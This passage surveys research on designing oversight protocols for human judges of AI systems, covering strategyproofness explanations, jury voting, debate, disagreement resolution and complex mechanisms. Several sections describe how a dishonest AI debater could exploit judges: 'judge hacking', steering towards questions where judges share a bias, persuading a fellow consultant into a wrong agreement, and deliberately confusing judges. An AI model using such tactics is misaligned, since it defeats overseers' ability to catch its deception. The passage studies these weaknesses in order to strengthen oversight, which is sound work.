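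Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues (2024), in *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants*, tested these descriptions on 542 people, 287 of them at Cornell and the rest online. Each participant learned one description, then played ten rounds against three computer players, ranking four prizes in each round. An 18-question quiz tested whether participants understood why it was best to rank the prizes honestly. One question asked whether ranking the most valuable prize second could ever be to their advantage.

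| What participants learned | Quiz score | Honest rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing about the mechanism | 54% | 48% |
| How it works, in the usual description | 56% | 56% |
| How it works, with the menu worked out in full | 58% | 50% |
| A textbook statement that it is strategy-proof | 62% | 53% |
| The two menu steps, without the calculation | 71% | 59% |

Of the people who learned the usual description, 76% could work out a match without a mistake on their first attempt. Yet they scored only two points higher on the quiz than people who had learned almost nothing. The short menu description taught the point best, but its average effect on behaviour was small, and four in ten rankings were still dishonest.

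Most participants who scored above roughly 75% to 80% on the quiz ranked honestly 80% to 100% of the time, while those who scored lower did so about half the time, whatever their exact score. Understanding a little more therefore seems to make no difference until a person grasps the whole idea. This is a correlation, though, and people who do well on quizzes may also take more care with their rankings. Even so, a designer could reasonably test raters after the explanation and keep teaching those who score too low. Online participants understood less than the Cornell students and gained less from the better descriptions, so this approach may work less well for annotators recruited online.

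### Just telling people what to do

A designer can also skip the explanation and simply advise people to be honest. The American medical match does this, yet in the experiment described earlier, nearly a quarter of recent applicants still submitted false rankings. Li adds that the Israeli psychology match gave applicants a lecture for a general audience showing that honesty was best, but some were clearly not convinced.

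These cases show that advice often fails, but not how much worse people would do without it. Li notes that few laboratory experiments have studied advice, and cites a 2022 experiment by Masuda and colleagues as an exception. Experimenters may avoid the subject because a participant who follows advice may only be trying to please them. That matters less in oversight, where a designer needs honest reports even if people give them only out of obedience. In the experiment by Danz and colleagues on reporting probabilities, students who were told only that honesty was best made fewer false reports than those who also saw the exact payment odds.

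Advice works only if the designer knows the best strategy and can describe it in terms the person can act on. Someone who knows her own rating can follow the advice "report your true rating", but a judge can't follow "vote for the debater who is right", because she doesn't know which debater that is. She can follow advice about procedure, such as "ignore any point the other side had no chance to answer".

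### Smaller moves in a better order

Changing the order of moves can remove the need for an explanation. Li's subjects made far fewer mistakes when they picked prizes in turn than when they ranked them in advance. Players who pick in turn can see what the others have taken, and people reason more easily about events they have observed than about hypothetical ones.

Splitting up a decision can also make it harder. Suppose software asks a judge five questions about a debate, one at a time, and she answers each on its merits. Now suppose that after each answer she also chooses which branch of the argument to explore. To choose well, she has to imagine where each branch might lead, and a bad first choice may mean she never sees the flaw. Pycia and Troyan found the same need for foresight in some of what they call millipede games, such as the earlier one in which two people take turns to claim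 an object or pass.

A designer can check for this by asking whether the judge could answer the current question correctly without knowing that more would follow. If so, the split adds no need for foresight. Deciding when to end a debate fails this check.

Making the moves in a protocol smaller doesn't have to mean adding more of them. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports experiments with AI judges on code and logic problems, where most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. The paper recommends checking, before using debate on a new kind of question, that the critic knows better than the judge and that the judge tests the criticism instead of trusting it.

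Protocols that use small moves usually also give players feedback. Michael and colleagues proposed in 2023 that developers recruit skilled judges without expertise in the subject, train them to state their confidence accurately and give them continuous feedback. They also wanted judges to practise on questions that exploit social and cognitive biases, or on which people hold strong false beliefs. Practice helped bidders in auctions, but students in a study by Danz and colleagues reported less truthfully once they saw the odds of payment their reports had earned. A judge probably benefits more from learning whether her verdict was right than from studying what each possible verdict would have paid.

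### More judges

If three judges decide independently and each is right with probability *p*, the majority is right when all three are or when exactly two are, which has probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*) = 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

If three judges are each right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right 64.8% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35.2% of the time. With 101 judges, the figures are about 98% and 2%. A designer therefore needs to know whether the judges are right more or less than half the time. Lay judges can be either. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, judges were below 50% before a debate and above it afterwards, so taking a majority vote before the debate would have reduced accuracy.

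A majority vote among many judges can still be unreliable if they share a bias, even when each judge is right more than half the time on average. Suppose each judge is right 75% of the time on three-quarters of the questions but only 15% of the time on the rest, where a common misconception misleads them, which makes each judge right 60% of the time overall. A very large jury would get nearly all of the first group right and nearly all of the second group wrong, so its accuracy would level off at 75%. On the misleading questions, a jury of three would be right only 6% of the time, compared with 15% for a single judge. A dishonest debater who could steer the argument towards those questions would therefore prefer to face a jury.

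In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) call this kind of exploitation "judge hacking". As Carro and colleagues describe their argument, systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win, and a diverse jury might prevent this because its members would make different mistakes. They don't expect a larger jury to help when its members share a bias. They also argue that designers should look at a jury's accuracy on the worst claims a debater could bring, because a jury that is accurate on average may still misjudge those claims.

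Correlated errors reduce the value of each extra judge. By a standard formula, *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation *r* carry as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) puts the value of a panel of nine language models at about two independent votes. A correlation of 0.44 would produce that figure, and at that correlation even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than 2.3.

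Carro and colleagues tested several of these ideas with AI judges. Enlarging panels from three judges to seven made no significant difference to accuracy under any method of combining their answers. After judges discussed a debate, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven drawn from five models, but fell from 50.9% to 48.1% in panels of seven copies of one model. In panels of three copies of one model, judges in the minority changed their answers during discussion 25% of the time, compared with 8% for those in the majority. When the panel had to agree, these rates were 54% and 5%. Minority judges in these panels yielded to the majority whether or not it was right.

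The best-supported arrangement for human judges is to have them read the debate and vote separately, perhaps with more weight given to confident votes. Nobody has yet tested a human jury whose members were chosen because they make different mistakes. Choosing people of different ages and occupations may not be enough, since they can still share a misconception, such as one about supersonic airliners.

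### Letting the AI systems agree

A judge who can't tell which of two arguments is right might do better if the AI systems settled the matter between themselves. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, borrow this idea from human mediation. Their protocol, disagreement resolution, starts when two AI consultants give different answers to a question:

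1. Each consultant explains its answer.
2. Each reads the other's explanation and identifies the crux, the premise or step on which the disagreement depends.
3. Each reconsiders how likely the two answers are, then keeps its own or adopts the other's, and gives a new explanation.
4. They repeat this until they agree or run out of turns.
5. The judge reads the exchange and gives a final answer.

The consultants may agree on the right answer, agree on a wrong one or fail to agree. Jiang and colleagues call the second result an agreement trap. Write *T*, *W* and *D* for the chances of the three results, and suppose that the judge accepts any agreement and otherwise picks the right consultant with probability *q*. Leaving out small error terms, she is right with probability

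*T* + *qD*.

In an ordinary debate neither side may switch, so she is right with probability *q*. Since *T* + *W* + *D* = 1, disagreement resolution does better whenever

*q* < *T* / (*T* + *W*).

Suppose the consultants agree on the right answer 50% of the time, agree on a wrong one 20% of the time and fail to agree the other 30%. Under disagreement resolution, a judge who can only guess is right 65% of the time, compared with 50% in a debate. The two protocols are equally accurate for a judge who picks the right debater 71% of the time. A judge who picks the right debater 80% of the time is right only 74% of the time under disagreement resolution, because she accepts the consultants' wrong agreements.

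Jiang and colleagues prove a theorem that disagreement resolution is at least as good as debate for a sufficiently weak judge if the consultants are reasonably well calibrated. Calibration normally means that stated confidence matches how often a system is right. The proof needs something stronger, and it works if the consultants usually place most of their confidence in the right answer. Their definition of calibration doesn't ensure this, because it would give a perfect score to a consultant that was certain of a wrong answer and stuck to it. The proof also assumes that at least one consultant starts with the right answer, that both follow their instructions, and that the judge nearly always accepts an agreement.

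In experiments with no human participants, AI judges answering three sets of expert-level questions were right 62.1% of the time with disagreement resolution and 49.2% with debate. The debate figure is about what a judge would get by picking one of the two consultants at random.

Jiang and colleagues write that debate and disagreement resolution are similarly vulnerable to a fundamentally dishonest model. That seems too generous to disagreement resolution, their own protocol. In debate, an honest debater facing a dishonest one has a reason to keep objecting until the end. In disagreement resolution, a dishonest consultant only has to persuade the other consultant, and the judge will then accept their answer without hearing an objection. The method looks useful for competent systems that make honest mistakes, but much less useful when a developer suspects deception.

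### A debate redesigned for lay judges

Suppose a 60-page contract governs a company's purchase of software, and the question is whether the supplier may raise its price in the first year. Alice says it may not and Bob says it may. In an ordinary free-form debate, they take turns for as long as the judge likes, and then she decides who is right. A version for lay judges could go as follows:

1. Alice and Bob write their opening arguments at the same time, in at most 100 words. Each quotes a passage, and software checks the quotations against the contract. Alice quotes clause 14, which fixes the price for twelve months. Bob quotes clause 31, which lets the supplier pass on higher costs at any time.
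2. The debaters try to agree on one question that would settle the dispute. They choose whether clause 14 overrides clause 31. If they couldn't agree, each would propose a question and software would pick one at random.
3. Each writes one reply about that question only. Alice points out that clause 31 begins with the words "subject to clause 14".
4. Three judges separately answer the question with "yes", "no" or "can't tell". Before answering, each goes through a short checklist, which asks whether she has found the words in the contract that support her answer and whether length or technical language has swayed her.
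5. Software takes the majority answer and declares the winner by a rule that everyone knew beforehand. If most judges can't tell, there is no verdict.
6. Some of the contracts are ones that lawyers have already settled. Judges learn whether they got these right, and the developer pays them for their accuracy on the narrow questions.

| Change | Evidence so far | Standing for lay judges |
|---|---|---|
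| Simultaneous speeches | Carro and colleagues used them because earlier judges had tended to favour the second speaker | Plausible, no separate test |
| Checked quotations | Both experiments with the most accurate human judges had them | Good, but mixed up with the judges' practice |
| Word limits | They stopped a trained critic from winning through length | Tested on AI judges |
| Agreeing on the crux | Jiang and colleagues' experiments | Tested on AI judges with cooperative systems |
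| A single reply | AI judges did as well without later rebuttals, and people often stopped too early | Some support |
| One narrow question | Calculations about small checks | Conjecture |
| A checklist | Proposed as a remedy for bias in trained judges | Conjecture |
| Three separate votes | Carro and colleagues' reanalysis of individual verdicts | Some support, if most judges are right after reading |
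| Practice with known answers | Auctions, and the debate experiments with practised judges | Indirect support |

Liu and colleagues mention checklists, explicit criteria and training as proposed remedies for biased judgment in general, but their experiment on rhetorical tricks didn't test any of them. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* concludes that, with current models and protocols, debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless something restricts them, so the word limits are probably worthwhile even though they also hinder an honest critic.

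The second step is the riskiest because the verdict then depends on one question. If each judge answers it correctly 70% of the time, the majority is right 78.4% of the time. If Bob proposes a question that each judge gets right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35.2% of the time, and the fixed rule turns a wrong majority answer into a wrong verdict on the whole contract. The answer "can't tell" protects only against confusion that the judges notice. Someone who has never read a contract may be sure that "subject to clause 14" means the opposite of what it does, and she won't learn its meaning from a narrower question or a second vote.

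To show which changes matter, an experiment should compare an ordinary debate with the full redesign and with versions that each leave out one change. The first changes to test this way are the agreed question and the checklist, which have the least evidence behind them. The experiment should use debaters trained to win, since debaters that only follow instructions may not look for questions that confuse the judges.

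### The case for a mechanism that isn't simple

Jiangtao Li and Piotr Dworczak (2024) question the assumption behind all these remedies, that designers should make the best move easy to find. In *Are Simple Mechanisms Optimal when Agents are Unsophisticated?*, they argue that a designer who faces unsophisticated people may do better by confusing some of them. They call a mechanism simple if everyone can identify a single best strategy. In a complex mechanism, some people can't identify one, and the designer can't predict what they will do. Li and Dworczak show that the designer may still prefer the complex mechanism, no matter what the confused people choose.

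In their example, a platform arranges a sale between two traders, Ann and Ben, either of whom may buy or sell, and the buyer pays the platform a fee. With the figures scaled up to whole dollars, the item is worth $0 or $2 to Ann and $1 or $3 to Ben, and the fee is $1. The platform first asks Ann whether she will sell to Ben for $0. If she refuses, it asks Ben whether he will sell to Ann for $1. The best obviously strategy-proof (OSP) mechanism stops there, while the complex one adds a third step, in which Ann may sell to Ben for $2.

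| Value to Ann | Value to Ben | Chance | Profit from the simple version | Profit with the third step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1 | 40% | $1 | $1 |
| $0 | $3 | 10% | $1 | $1 |
| $2 | $1 | 10% | $1 | $1 |
| $2 | $3 | 40% | $0 | $1 |
| Average | | | $0.60 | $1 |

The third step confuses Ann when the item is worth nothing to her. If she accepts the first offer, she breaks even. If she refuses, she may later sell for $2, or she may buy a worthless item from Ben for $2, including the fee. But a trade takes place either way, so the platform always earns its dollar.

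Li and Dworczak prove that such gains are possible for some objective whenever keeping a mechanism simple for one more kind of person forces the designer to change what others get. That constraint is common in voting. In other settings, including ordinary auctions of a single item, no complex mechanism is guaranteed to earn more on average than the best simple one.

The argument suits safety in one respect, because it assumes that confused people do whatever is worst for the designer. But it also averages over what people want, using probabilities that the designer knows. A safety designer often can't do that, because an AI system may be able to choose which situations arise. To be safe, a complex protocol therefore has to do at least as well as the simple one in every row of the table, as the trading platform does.

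In Li and Dworczak's voting example, a complex rule does better than the best simple one on average, but not in every case. Two voters choose among options A, B and C, and the designer cares most about the less satisfied voter. The best obviously strategy-proof (OSP) rule, which is the simple one, lets the first voter decide. Under the complex rule, she may choose A, choose B, or let the second voter pick between A and C. If her order is C, B, A, she doesn't know whether to play safe with B or let the second voter pick. When all combinations of preferences are equally likely, the complex rule gives the designer a better average result whatever she does. But if the second voter's order is C, A, B, both voters like C best, and the simple rule gives it to them. If the first voter plays safe under the complex rule, they get B, the second voter's last choice. An adversary who could choose the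 voters' preferences would choose this case.

Li and Dworczak also assume that the way a confused person decides doesn't depend on what the other players privately know. This is a problem in a debate, because an AI system that knows its claim is false is talking to the judge while she decides. It can try to confuse her in exactly the cases where her confusion does the most harm.

One part of the argument does carry over. A designer shouldn't reject a protocol just because it will confuse some people, since the damage they can do may be small in every case. The median of three ratings has no OSP version, but if two raters are honest, a confused third can't move the result outside the range between their ratings. If the two honest raters both say 9, the result is 9 whatever the third says. The OSP alternative with two fixed votes at 5 would give 5 if the confused rater said 5 or less. The median's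 protection fails if two of the three raters are confused, so the designer also has to make sure that an AI system can't mislead two raters in the same way.
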